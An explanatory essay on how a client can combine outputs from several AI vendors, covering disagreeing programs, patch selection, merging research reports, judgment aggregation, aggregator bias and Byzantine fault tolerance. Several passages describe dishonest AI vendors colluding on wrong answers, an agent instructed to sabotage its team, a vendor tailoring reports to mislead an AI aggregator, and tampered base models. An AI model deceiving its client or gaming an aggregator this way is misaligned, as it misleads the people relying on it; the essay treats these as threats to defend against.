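Suppose the company treats amounts within a tolerance of one cent as equal, and three programs return €65.74, €65.75 and €65.76. The middle amount matches both of the others, but they don't match each other, so the clusters depend on which program the client starts with. Rounding every output to the same number of digits avoids this, although two nearly equal amounts can still round to different values.

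A program that uses the current date or random numbers can return different outputs for the same input. If an interest function uses today's date for an unpaid invoice, two correct programs that run on either side of midnight return different amounts. The client should give every program the same fixed date. A program that uses random numbers, for example to pick invoices for an audit, needs the same starting value, called a seed, on each run. Two programs with the same seed may still use the random numbers differently, in which case the client can check properties of the output instead, such as whether the program picked the required number of invoices and no invoice twice. Running each program twice on the same input is an easy way to find out which ones have this problem. Jiang and colleagues did not test any remedy for it.

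### The consistent comparison problem

Correct programs can also give very different outputs because computers store most fractions only approximately. Suppose a contract waives any interest below €40. Interest at 7.3% a year on a €10,000 invoice paid 20 days late is exactly €40. One program does all the multiplication first, gets 40 and charges it. Another divides the yearly rate by 365 first, gets 39.99999999999999 and charges nothing. Both follow the contract, but their outputs are €40 apart, so a comparison that tolerates a few cents would still count them as different.

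Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that nobody can guarantee that separately written programs will make the same decision when it depends on comparing numbers of limited precision. A vote can therefore fail to find a majority even when no program has failed. Ron and colleagues' experiment included an example of this problem, in which some Gemini programs differed from the reference program on conditions about angles.

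Rounding to the nearest cent before the comparison fixes this invoice but can create mismatches on others. If the true interest is €39.995, one program may compute 39.99499999 and another 39.99500001, which round to €39.99 and €40.00.

Each decision can also affect the next. Bishop gives the example of two trains approaching the same stretch of track. A control program can safely stop either train and let the other pass. But if the system votes on each signal separately, it could combine parts of two safe plans into an unsafe one, so the programs have to agree on the whole plan. One remedy is to make them vote on intermediate results before each important decision. This forces all the programs into a similar structure, which may bring back some of the shared mistakes the client wanted to avoid.

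Other systems can tolerate the problem. Bishop notes that near the limit at which a reactor protection system must act, shutting down and continuing are both acceptable, and new readings soon resolve the disagreement. The interest function can avoid the problem by calculating in whole numbers, which computers store exactly. Instead of dividing, the program checks whether 10,000 × 73 × 20 is at least 40 × 365 × 1,000. Both sides equal 14,600,000, so every program charges the €40. The client has to ask for this method in the specification, and it doesn't work for calculations that need square roots or angles.

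### Choosing among patches

Much of the code that clients buy changes software they already have. The vendor returns a patch, which is a set of edits to files in the project's repository (its full collection of code). A patch has no single output to record, so the client can apply each patch to a separate copy of the repository, run the same tests on every copy, and use each list of passes and failures as that patch's signature.

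If the vendors also write tests, the client can run each vendor's tests on every other vendor's patch. Suppose four vendors fix the same bug, and only one vendor's patch passes a test that vendor wrote. Either that vendor noticed something the others missed, or the test requires a detail the client never asked for. The client can read that one test instead of all four patches.

Comparing patches as text would reject many good patches. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a collection for judging software tests, covers 619 tasks with an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches each, even after near-duplicates were removed. "Correct" here means that a patch passed the official tests, which does not prove that the code is correct. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) reports that patches that pass the same tests can also differ measurably in speed, so a client can use speed to choose among them.

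Many systems choose patches by their text or by a model's opinion. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) surveyed entries to SWE-bench, a test made from real problem reports in open-source projects. One entry chose the patch whose text was closest in meaning to the others. ByteDance's MarsCode Agent put the patches into a standard form and had a model vote on them. Zencoder ran four agents in parallel and had OpenAI's o3-mini pick one of their patches. On the Verified version of the test, Zencoder solved 70% of the problems and MarsCode solved 50%. These scores don't show which selection method is better, because the agents that wrote the patches differed too.

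More recent work holds the patches fixed so that selection methods can be compared. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) assembled patches from seven models by five companies for 300 problems in several programming languages. *Capability Sheaves for Compositional Agent-Harness Repair* (2026) used 160 of those problems. Removing exact duplicates from the models' 1,097 patches left 875, so exact matching would have grouped few of them. A selection program developed on other repositories chose a patch that solved the problem in 127 of the 160 cases (79%). That is a good rate, but the best single model's solution rate is needed to judge whether paying for seven was worthwhile.

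A figure called "best of eight" or "oracle" can overstate the results a client would get. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) uses eight patches per problem and counts a problem as solved under this measure if at least one passes the hidden tests. The client doesn't know which patch that is, so the figure is an upper limit on what selection could achieve.

*A Single Patch Is Not Enough* combines edits from several patches into a new one instead of choosing among them. No vendor has tested the new patch, so the client has to run all the tests again.

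### Choosing one program or running them all

Once the company has its four interest functions, it can compare them before release and look for one to install that is right on every input, or it can keep several running and vote on every invoice. Voting only needs a majority to be right on each invoice, so it can work even when no single program is always right. Suppose three programs fail on different invoices because one mishandles leap days, another early payments and the third credit notes. A good set of inputs shows three different signatures, so there is no cluster to choose. A vote is still right on every invoice, because the other two programs always agree.

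Voting also protects against cases that nobody thought to test before release, but the company has to maintain every version. If the contract changes, it needs several new functions and has to compare them all again. If a program that tracks a supplier's balance loses a vote, somebody has to correct its balance, or the mistake will carry over into the next invoice. The consistent comparison problem also arises in daily operation, where a split vote can hold up a payment.

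Selection before release lets the company repair the errors it finds. If a comparison exposes D's error on early payments, the company can ask vendor D for a corrected program. A vote would hide the error on every early payment until a second program failed too. Selection can also match or beat voting when good programs are common, as they were in Ron and colleagues' experiment.

If the company keeps several programs running, two may serve it better than three. Bishop calculates the risk from the probability p that a program has no faults, on the pessimistic assumption that any two faulty programs share the same fault. The probability that at least two of three programs are faultless is p² × (3 − 2p). Two programs that stop when they disagree are unsafe only if both are faulty, which has probability (1 − p)². If p is 0.9, the risk is 2.8% for three programs and 1% for two. Two programs hold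 up more invoices, since any disagreement stops the payment until a person has looked at it, but that delay is acceptable for interest on a late invoice. An aircraft can't wait, so the Airbus design that Bishop describes has several such pairs. When the two computers in a pair differ by more than a set amount, the pair shuts down and another pair, running a different mix of programs, takes over.

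## How can reports that never match be combined?

A client can run two interest functions on the same invoices and compare the outputs. It can't compare two reports on a supplier this way, because almost every sentence differs even when both reports are right. The company in the example can choose one report, have a model merge them into a new one, or split them into separate claims and compare those, but each option loses something.

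### Three reports on one supplier

Suppose that three vendors each write a report on the same cardboard supplier. The table lists what the reports contain on four points.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | €48 million | €61 million | €52 million |
| Bank debt | €30 million | not mentioned | €30 million |
| Owners | the founder's family | the founder's two daughters | the founder's family |
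| Lawsuits | not mentioned | not mentioned | a customer demands €3 million |

All three sales figures are correct, though they seem to conflict. A gives the supplier's own sales for 2024, and C gives them for 2025. B gives the 2025 sales of the whole group, which includes a sister company. The average of the three, €53.7 million, doesn't describe any company in any year. Mixing up the figures can also distort calculations that use them. The supplier's debt is 58% of its own 2025 sales, but only 49% if a model divides A's debt figure by B's sales figure.

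Only vendor C mentions the lawsuit. The other two may have searched the court records and found nothing, or they may never have looked. Suppose each vendor finds a real lawsuit half the time, independently of the others. If the company keeps only what at least two vendors report, it learns of half the real lawsuits, which is no better than hiring one vendor. If it keeps everything any vendor reports, it learns of 87.5%.

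Keeping everything also lets in more mistakes. Suppose each vendor wrongly reports a lawsuit for 2% of the suppliers that have none, perhaps by confusing two companies with similar names. With three vendors, about 6% of these suppliers get a false lawsuit in the file. If one supplier in ten really has a lawsuit pending, a lawsuit that only one of the three vendors reports is real about 42% of the time. Somebody should therefore open the court file that C cites before stating the lawsuit as fact or dismissing it.

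### Choosing one report

Choosing one report is the simplest option. The chosen report keeps its line of argument, and one vendor is answerable for all of it. But the company loses everything that only the other vendors found. If it picks A's report because it is the best written, it loses the lawsuit, which A's report doesn't mention.

To choose automatically, a client can ask each agent how confident it is and take the most confident answer. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with five runs of the same model in *Explore Before Committing*. The method gained 5 to 13.5 points over a single run on two sets of hard factual questions, but only 0.4 to 2.6 points on ResearchRubrics, a set of open-ended research tasks with detailed marking criteria. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, used eight runs on the same research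 tasks, with results ranging from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 1.9.

Lee and colleagues explain that a short answer tends to be clearly right or wrong, whereas the good parts of long reports are spread over several runs, so no single run is best throughout. Confidence is probably an even worse guide across separate vendors, because a vendor whose agent always reports 95% confidence would win every time.

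### Merging the reports with a model

A model can instead read all the reports and write a new one. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, tested this on 100 research questions in fields such as finance, law and medicine. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each answered every question separately, without web search. Grok 4.6, which was not in this group, then combined the answers in two stages. As the analyst, it organized their contents into agreements, conflicts, calculations and sources, and made an outline. As the writer, it wrote the final answer from the analyst's notes without seeing the original answers. Wu and colleagues call this arrangement the council. A judge model marked every answer against its question's 16 to 77 criteria.

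The council scored 70.98 on average, and Claude Opus 5 alone scored 70.52. The difference of 0.47 points has a 95% interval of −0.69 to 1.61, so the council may be no better than the best single model. Each scored higher than the other on 49 questions, and they tied on two. The council clearly beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 64.81, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 62.65. Majority votes also beat the average vendor but did not reliably beat the best one. The council produced almost three times as much text as Claude alone, counting the three original answers and the analyst's notes.

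Even someone who knew the scores in advance and picked the best original answer to each question would have averaged 72.35, only 1.8 points more than Claude.

Wu and colleagues also tried direct merging, in which Grok read the three answers and wrote the final one in a single step. It scored 69.12, 1.87 points below the council (95% interval 0.33 to 3.48). But Grok's provider returned two version labels during the experiment. All the council's answers carried one label, and so did 68 of the 100 direct merges. On those 68 questions, direct merging beat the council by 1.69 points (interval 0.62 to 2.80), so the council must have led by about nine points on the 32 with the other label. A difference between the two versions of Grok could explain the council's whole lead. Wu and colleagues made this split after the experiment, and the labels don't show what changed in the model, so it is unclear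 which way of merging is better.

The study is more informative about what merging loses. For each criterion that rewards good content, Wu and colleagues counted how many of the original answers met it and checked whether the merged answer did too.

| Original answers that met the criterion | Number of criteria | Also met by the council | Also met by direct merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% |
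| Two | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 933 | 2.3% | 2.4% |

Two thirds of the points the council lost had appeared in only one answer, even though the analyst was told to keep useful unique contributions and not to treat agreement as proof. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports a separate test in which blending several models' answers kept about a quarter of the good ideas that came from a single model. A merge tends to drop findings like C's lawsuit.

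The true loss in the council study may be smaller than 49%. If the judge credits one answer with a point by mistake, the merged answer appears to lose a "unique" point. The judge could also mark the same content differently from one answer to another. In a question about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans, the final answer included a list from the analyst's notes almost word for word, but the list still received a lower mark than the originals because the criterion required case studies.

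Two of the questions show the benefits and drawbacks of a careful analyst. One was about the market for structural steel in New Zealand. One model supplied a table of employment by year, and another explained how to estimate figures that official statistics lack. The analyst's notes on some incompatible project figures included the instruction "Do not combine into a false average without stating methods". The company needs the same advice for its three sales figures. The final answer presented the employment table as an estimate and scored 88.1, compared with 81.7 for the best original.

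In the insurance question, the same caution lowered the score. The council's report did not rank the insurers, on the grounds that the wording of their policies had to be compared first, and it repeatedly described a budget of €15,000 as possibly too small. It scored 57.4, while the original reports scored between 57.5 and 65.8. A manager choosing a supplier may get a similarly unhelpful report if the merged version includes every vendor's reservations.

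### Splitting the reports into claims

The company can keep more of the unique findings if it compares the claims before anyone writes a new text. A model splits each report into statements that can be true or false on their own and adds the subject, date, scope and source to each. For example, "Sales were €52 million" becomes "The supplier, without its sister company, had sales of €52 million in 2025, according to its annual accounts." With these details, the three sales figures are separate claims that no longer conflict.

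The next step is to match claims that are about the same thing. If the model doesn't recognise that "the founder's family" and "the founder's two daughters" may be the same people, it splits one well-supported claim into two weaker ones. If it matches the group's sales with the supplier's own sales, it creates a false conflict. Three reports with 60 claims each contain 10,800 pairs of claims from different vendors. If the model wrongly matches one unrelated pair in 200, the company gets about 54 false matches. Sorting the claims by topic first avoids most of the comparisons, such as those between a lawsuit and a sales figure.

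Once the claims match, the company can see which vendors support each one and what sources they used. A and C agree on the debt, but if both took the figure from the same press release, the company has only one piece of evidence. It can accept claims that rest on separate sources, check those that conflict, and check the important ones that only one vendor makes. Splitting reports into claims takes more work than merging them, and it loses the reasoning that connects the claims. If a report explains that the supplier's profit fell because it replaced its main machine, splitting it puts the fall in profit and the new machine in separate entries, and the fall looks more worrying than it is.

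Comparing claims can also produce conclusions that no vendor reached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives the example of four medical experts who assess four vaccines for people over 65. Two think that vaccines A and B work, one thinks that D works but A doesn't, and one thinks that A works and that C works if B does. None of the four says that C works, but it follows from what three of them believe. Similarly, two findings may be alarming only when combined, such as one vendor's finding that the supplier sells most of its boxes to a single customer and another's that this customer is closing its factory.

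The experts also show why the company should record how many vendors support each claim. Three of the four think that A works, but pooling all the statements and removing duplicates leaves one statement for A and one against it.

### When majorities contradict each other

Voting claim by claim can give an impossible result if the claims depend on one another. Suppose the company's rules make a supplier eligible if it is solvent (able to pay its debts) and certified to sell recycled cardboard, and not otherwise. The vendors reach these judgments:

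| | Solvent? | Certified? | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | yes | no | no |
| Vendor B | no | yes | no |
| Vendor C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each vendor applies the rule correctly, but a majority finds the supplier solvent, a majority finds it certified, and a majority finds it ineligible. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges, where one majority may find that a contract was valid, another that the defendant broke it, and a third that the defendant is not liable. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma and prove that it is not limited to majority voting (*Aggregating sets of judgments*, 2002).

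Their theorem covers any rule that turns several people's yes-or-no judgments into one set of group judgments. They require the rule to work for every combination of consistent individual judgments, count everyone equally and treat every claim the same way. They also require the group to take a position on every claim, never contradict itself and accept whatever follows from what it has accepted. No rule can do all of this if the claims include two separate statements, the statement that both are true, and the denial of that statement.

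In the table, two of the three vendors support each of the statements "solvent", "certified" and "not eligible". A rule that counts vendors equally and treats claims alike must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, the supplier meets both conditions but is ineligible. If it rejects them, it must accept their opposites, because it has to take a position on every claim. The supplier is then eligible but neither solvent nor certified. Both outcomes break the company's eligibility rule.

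A client can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of these requirements. It can count the vendors' votes only on solvency and certification and work out eligibility from the results, but it would then approve a supplier that two of its three vendors consider ineligible. Or it can count only their votes on eligibility and reject the supplier, but it would then have no reason to give, since a majority found each condition met.

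Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, compared these two procedures using Condorcet's jury theorem. Voting on the conditions is always better if the group wants to be right for the right reasons. If being right is all that matters, it is usually better, but voting on the conclusion is sometimes better. Suppose each vendor is right about each condition 80% of the time, independently. If the supplier meets both conditions, voting on them approves it 80% of the time, and voting on eligibility only 70%. If the supplier fails one condition, voting on the conditions rejects it 91% of the time, and voting on eligibility 93%. A company that is much more afraid of approving a bad supplier than of losing a good one therefore has a small reason to vote on eligibility.

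The company could also let its most accurate vendor decide whenever the majorities conflict, but it would then accept that vendor's mistakes. Or it could accept a claim only if a large enough share of the vendors support it. To keep k linked claims consistent, the share has to be above (k − 1)/k, because at least one vendor must then support all the accepted claims, and that vendor is consistent. For the three claims in the table, this means more than two thirds of the votes, or all three vendors. The vendors don't all agree on any of these claims, so the company would have no answer. With 20 linked claims, the share rises to more than 95%, and any group of 20 or fewer vendors has to be unanimous.

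The majority judgments never conflict if the vendors can be ordered, for example from strictest to most lenient, so that for every claim, all the vendors that accept it come before or after all those that reject it. With an odd number of vendors, the majority then always matches the vendor in the middle. List and Pettit mention that discussion could bring a group closer to such an order, though they note doubts about whether it works. Discussion among the vendors would also make their judgments less independent.

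All of these remedies rely only on the vendors' judgments. The company can also look up the certificate in the issuer's register. If the certificate has expired, the company knows that the supplier is ineligible and why, without settling the dispute over solvency.

### Reading the work behind the answer

Claims are easier to check if the client can see the searches an agent ran and the pages it opened. Lee and colleagues at Princeton measured how much this record helps. They ran the same agent eight times on each task and kept the full logs, which together were too long for a model to read at once. Their aggregator starts with the eight final answers, then searches the logs for keywords, reads the relevant passages and writes a new answer. They compared it with an aggregator that read only the final answers.

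Across six sets of tasks, reading the logs added an average of 5.3 points for the weakest of three models, and 3.1 and 2.4 points for the two stronger ones. On the two sets that require long written answers, it added about 10 points for the weakest model and 4.5 and 2 points for the others, so stronger vendors may gain less from it. Reading the logs added only 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs, compared with 3.7% for merging the final answers.

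Shortening the logs did not work as well. When a model first summarised each log, aggregation cost 41% as much as the eight runs, and the long answers were worse than those produced without using the logs. When Lee and colleagues had the log-reading aggregator pick one of the eight answers instead of writing a new one, it did much worse on long answers, so access to the logs does not make up for what is lost by picking a single answer.

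These results may not carry over to separate vendors. All eight runs used the same model, so they probably shared more mistakes than different vendors would, and their logs had the same format. More importantly, an opaque vendor doesn't return its logs. But hiding the agent's internal reasoning from the aggregator lowered the average score by only 0.03 to 2.8 points, so most of the benefit must come from other parts of the log, such as the searches and the pages they returned.

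A vendor might agree to share that part without revealing its instructions or its agent's reasoning. The company could ask every vendor to return its sources, the passages it relied on and its calculations with its report. Lee and colleagues did not test such partial records, and the vendor would decide what to include. Even so, a quoted passage from the court file would let the company check the lawsuit in a few minutes.

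### Should vendors see each other's drafts?

The company could let the vendors read one another's drafts and settle their differences, but the lawsuit could then be overlooked. Suppose all three vendors have read the supplier's website and accounts, which look healthy, and only C knows about the lawsuit. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, in which the facts that everyone shares point to the wrong decision and a fact that only one group member has would correct it.

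Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a hidden-profile experiment in which groups of four agents running on the same Claude model discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. Each model took part in 400 rounds. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025) reports a similar gap across 15 models. Groups were right 30.1% of the time when the facts were spread among their members, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time.

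Anthropic designed the shared facts to mislead and compared discussion with one fully informed agent, not with separate votes. Agents that voted without talking might have done just as badly, since each would have seen mostly misleading facts. The experiment therefore supports giving all the facts to one reader more than it counts against discussion. The result for Mythos 5 also suggests that the problem may shrink as models improve.

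Discussion can also weaken the influence of a group's best member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams of agents tend to compromise between expert and non-expert views. Teams that compromise more do worse, and the effect grows with team size. The same tendency protects teams from sabotage, because a team's performance drops very little when one member is instructed to do harm. Vendors that talk C out of reporting a false lawsuit may also talk it out of reporting a real one. Discussion makes agreement harder to interpret as well, as Kota's study showed.

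Sharing is more useful when a group has to search a large area and can verify what it finds. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter as much computing. About half of the group's finds were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search, and in the rest of the code the two methods were about equally efficient. The agents on the forum chose where to look and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Both searches found only 12 of the same flaws, so a client that wants to miss as little as possible might use both methods.

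Vendors can also search more widely without communicating with one another. Zhou and colleagues had a model suggest up to five directions for a search and started a separate agent on each. The agents could change direction but could not see one another's work, so an early lead could not keep them all from exploring alternatives. Another agent then compared their evidence. On the open-ended research tasks, this method scored 0.5 to 2.3 points higher than choosing the most confident of five ordinary runs. The company could likewise suggest that A start with the court records, B with the accounts and C with the trade press, while still asking each for a full report. The vendors would then be less likely to miss the same things, although fewer of them might look closely at any one source.

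If the company wants the vendors to respond to one another, it should collect the separate reports first. It can then ask A and B whether the supplier is a party to the case in the court file C cites, and ask them to quote the passage that settles it. A second round costs more and takes longer, so the company should save it for claims that could change its decision.

### Bias in the aggregator

A model that chooses or merges reports may favour some for reasons unrelated to quality. For example, AI judges tend to favour their own text, even where human readers see no difference in quality. A client should therefore not use one vendor's base model to judge the others' reports, but the client may not know which models to avoid if the vendors don't disclose theirs.

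As precautions, Wu and colleagues chose an aggregator from outside the group and replaced the models' names with letters. But they left in any mannerisms that could identify a model, and they always presented the answers in the same order, with GPT first and Claude last. Earlier research that they cite examined whether AI judges favour answers because of their position or length. Because the order never changed, nobody can tell whether position affected what the council kept.

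The company can test its aggregator with old reports that its staff have already ranked. If the aggregator changes its choice when the reports swap places, it is responding to their order. If its mistakes repeatedly favour the same vendor, the aggregator and that vendor may share a base model, or the aggregator may favour that vendor's style. Splitting the reports into claims also helps because it removes most of the style and length before the aggregator compares them.

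A second judge is useful when the reports are close. Wu and colleagues had another model mark 30 of the 100 questions again. The two judges agreed only 60% of the time on whether the council or Claude had given the better answer. They agreed on 22 of the 30 questions when comparing the council with direct merging. A client using one AI judge to choose between two good reports would often get a different winner from another judge. If two judges disagree, the client can pick either report for routine purchases and have a person read both when the contract is large. Testing with old reports also has a limit, since a dishonest vendor can learn what the aggregator favours and write its next report to mislead the aggregator.

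## How many dishonest vendors can a pool tolerate?

A dishonest vendor can pick the most damaging wrong answer and agree on it with other vendors. Computer scientists use the term "Byzantine" for a participant that may do anything. How many such vendors a client can tolerate depends mostly on who compares the answers and whether the vendors are really separate.

### The Byzantine generals

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes an army camped around an enemy city. A commander sends the lieutenants an order, attack or retreat, by messenger, and the lieutenants can also send messages to one another. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one the commander sent. In a computer system, the commander might be a sensor and the lieutenants the processors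 that read it.

With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because the commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 is loyal and truthfully reports the order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before and therefore attacks. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the commander's direct order and retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

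The same limit applies to larger groups. If some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could each simulate f of them and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Agreement therefore takes at least 3f + 1 participants. Four are enough for one traitor if each lieutenant passes on the order it received and follows the majority of the three orders it then holds. If one lieutenant is the traitor, the other two each hold at least two true copies. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants hold the same three orders and make the same decision.

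The traitors in these examples succeed because they can tell different people different things and nobody can prove it. If the generals sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, Lieutenant 1 can see the commander's signature on both orders. Lamport and colleagues show that the problem can be solved with any number of traitors if messages are signed.

### Why the client's problem is easier

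The company that asks about clause 14 is in a better position than the generals. It asks every vendor directly, collects the answers before any vendor has seen another's, and decides alone. Since the company is the only voter, a dishonest vendor can't tell different voters different things.

If honest vendors all return the same right answer, a pool of 2f + 1 vendors is enough to tolerate f dishonest ones. At least f + 1 vendors are honest, so the right answer gets at least f + 1 votes and any wrong answer gets at most f. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) gives the same number for replicated computers, where the client accepts a result once f + 1 of them have returned it.

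If f of 2f vendors are dishonest, half might answer yes and half no. The client would see the same votes whichever half was lying, so no rule for counting them can reveal the right answer.

If at most f vendors are dishonest, f + 1 vendors are enough to detect a dishonest answer. At least one of them is honest, so if all the answers match, they match the honest one. But a dishonest vendor can force the client to pay for a review of every question by disagreeing every time.

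Which protection a client gets depends on t, the number of matching votes it requires. A wrong answer can't pass if t is greater than f, the number of dishonest vendors, and the right answer always passes if there are at least t honest vendors (n − f ≥ t). The table applies this to five vendors.

| Matching votes required | Dishonest vendors that can't get a wrong answer accepted | Dishonest vendors that can't block the right answer |
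|---|---|---|
| 3 | up to 2 | up to 2 |
| 4 | up to 3 | 1 |
| 5 | up to 4 | 0 |

These numbers apply when the client counts the votes itself. Schneider points out that a voter inside the client fails only when the client does, so it adds no new risk. If the company pays an outside service to combine the answers, that service can return any answer, even if every vendor is honest.

Late answers raise the number of vendors needed. If one of three vendors is dishonest and an honest one misses the deadline, the company has one right answer and one wrong one and can't tell which is which. To cope with f dishonest vendors and f late honest ones, it needs 3f + 1 vendors. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) makes a similar argument for computers on the internet, where a slow machine is hard to tell from one that refuses to reply.

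### When honest vendors differ

Lamport and colleagues note that majority voting works only if all the processors without faults produce the same output. Honest AI vendors often word the same answer differently. Suppose five vendors each write a sentence on how the company can end a contract. The three honest ones write "Give 60 days' written notice", "Write to the supplier 60 days ahead" and "Written notice is due 60 days before you leave". The two dishonest ones both write "No notice is needed". A program that compares the exact text counts two votes for the wrong answer and one for each version of the right one, so a plurality rule picks the wrong answer.

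Requiring three matching votes stops the two dishonest vendors, but it leaves the company without an answer. The company would do better to ask for the number of days instead of a sentence, so that the honest vendors' answers can match. Otherwise it needs a model to group the sentences by meaning, and any mistake by that model can change the result.

Honest vendors can also give different answers because they received different inputs. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a faulty radar that sends different readings to different processors. A seller's website can show different prices to different agents. The company can save one copy of the page and send it to every vendor, which gives them all the same input but doesn't help if the information on the page is false.

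Honest vendors make mistakes even with identical inputs, and a dishonest vendor can vote for the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the majority is correct on yes-or-no questions if each honest vendor is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and each dishonest vendor always returns the wrong answer.

| Vendors in total | None dishonest | One dishonest | Two dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
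| 3 | 97.2% | 81.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.8% | 72.9% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 91.9% |

With one dishonest vendor among three, the majority is right only if both honest vendors are right, so the company would do better with a single honest vendor. To keep the original guarantee, f must count the honest vendors that make the same mistake as well as the dishonest ones. So the company needs five vendors to withstand one dishonest vendor and one honest error on the same question.

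Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, argue that AI models need less protection than this literature suggests. They work at Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents. They note that tolerating f malicious faults takes 3f + 1 participants, but say that models err without malice. They therefore treat a wrong answer like a crash and conclude that 2f + 1 agents and a majority vote should be enough.

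A client that counts the votes itself needs only 2f + 1 vendors to tolerate f faulty ones, even if those are malicious, because the vendors don't have to agree among themselves. Schneider shows that f + 1 machines are enough if a faulty machine always stops and never returns a wrong result, because the client can then trust any answer that arrives. But a model that makes a mistake usually returns an answer anyway, so a crash is a poor comparison.

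Malice matters more for Patel and colleagues' reliability figures, because dishonest vendors would deliberately converge on the same wrong answer. Patel and colleagues calculate that if each of five agents errs 5% of the time, the majority errs only 0.11% of the time, and that adding agents when the vote is close, up to thirteen in all, brings this down to 3.4 errors per million. They assume that errors are independent and that agents rarely converge on the same wrong answer. If the agents all misread the same one task in every thousand, the majority is wrong at least 1,000 times per million, however many agents vote.

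### Numbers and the median

If the answer is a number, honest vendors' answers don't have to match exactly, because the client can take the median. If at most f of 2f + 1 reports are dishonest, the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest reports.

This holds because the median is in position f + 1, so f + 1 reports are equal to or below it. At most f of those are dishonest, so at least one is honest, and the median can't be lower than the lowest honest report. By the same reasoning, f + 1 reports are equal to or above the median, so it can't be higher than the highest honest report.

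Suppose five vendors estimate the cardboard supplier's 2025 sales. Three are honest and report €50 million, €52 million and €53 million, and two are dishonest and report €900 million each. The median is €53 million, while the average is €391 million. The median protects the company less when honest reports are far apart. If the honest reports were €20 million, €50 million and €90 million, the two dishonest vendors could push the median to either end of that range.

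*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) applies the idea to reports that contain several numbers. Some agents answer a question, and others score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The system combines the scores for each answer with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the reports. When each report is a single number and the number of reports is odd, this is the ordinary median.

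With several numbers, the geometric median can leave the honest range, but dishonest evaluators can drag it only so far. Suppose that the scores of h honest evaluators all lie within a distance r of some point c, that there are f dishonest evaluators, and that D is the distance from c to the geometric median. Compared with c, the geometric median is at least D − 2r farther from each honest report and at most D closer to each dishonest one. Because its total distance is the smallest possible, h × (D − 2r) can't exceed f × D. If h is greater than f, this gives:

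D ≤ 2hr / (h − f)

With eight honest evaluators, the limit is about 2.3r for one dishonest evaluator, 8r for six and 16r for seven. Jo and Park tested this arrangement on a question with ten answers, one of them from a dishonest agent. The dishonest evaluators gave that answer full marks and all the others zero. The system still picked a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators but picked the dishonest agent's answer with seven. Jo and Park attribute the failure to the geometric median's tolerance limit, but seven out of fifteen is still a minority, which is within that limit. The formula suggests a better explanation. The result can move a long way if the honest evaluators are far apart, and their total scores for one of the correct answers ranged from 19 to 100.

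On 100 difficult exam questions, Jo and Park's system answered 71 correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two methods in which agents vote on one agent's proposal. They didn't run the voting methods but assumed that a vote would approve an answer about a third or halfway down the ranking, so the result is weak evidence that their system would beat the voting methods in practice.

### What counts as one fault?

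A client that hires five vendors can withstand two dishonest ones only if the vendors can't fail together. Castro and Liskov write that keeping failures independent when somebody may attack the system requires different operating systems, root passwords, administrators and implementations of the program. For AI vendors, the equivalent is different owners, base models and subcontractors.

Two vendors that use the same base model should count as one possible fault, because someone who tampers with the model can spoil both answers. Two vendors with the same owner should also count as one. Suppose vendors A and B have the same owner, C and D use the same base model, and E is separate. A dishonest owner and a tampered model are only two faults, but they can produce four wrong answers out of five. This pool can tolerate one fault, the same as a pool of three separate vendors. Counting C and D as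 one is cautious, since vendors that share a model don't share every mistake.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines systems in which one participant can appear under several names. If each participant can hold g names, the share of dishonest participants the system can tolerate is divided by g. In a pool of eleven vendors, the six honest ones can normally outvote five dishonest ones. If each owner can run three vendors unnoticed, the client is safe against only one dishonest owner, because two would control six votes.

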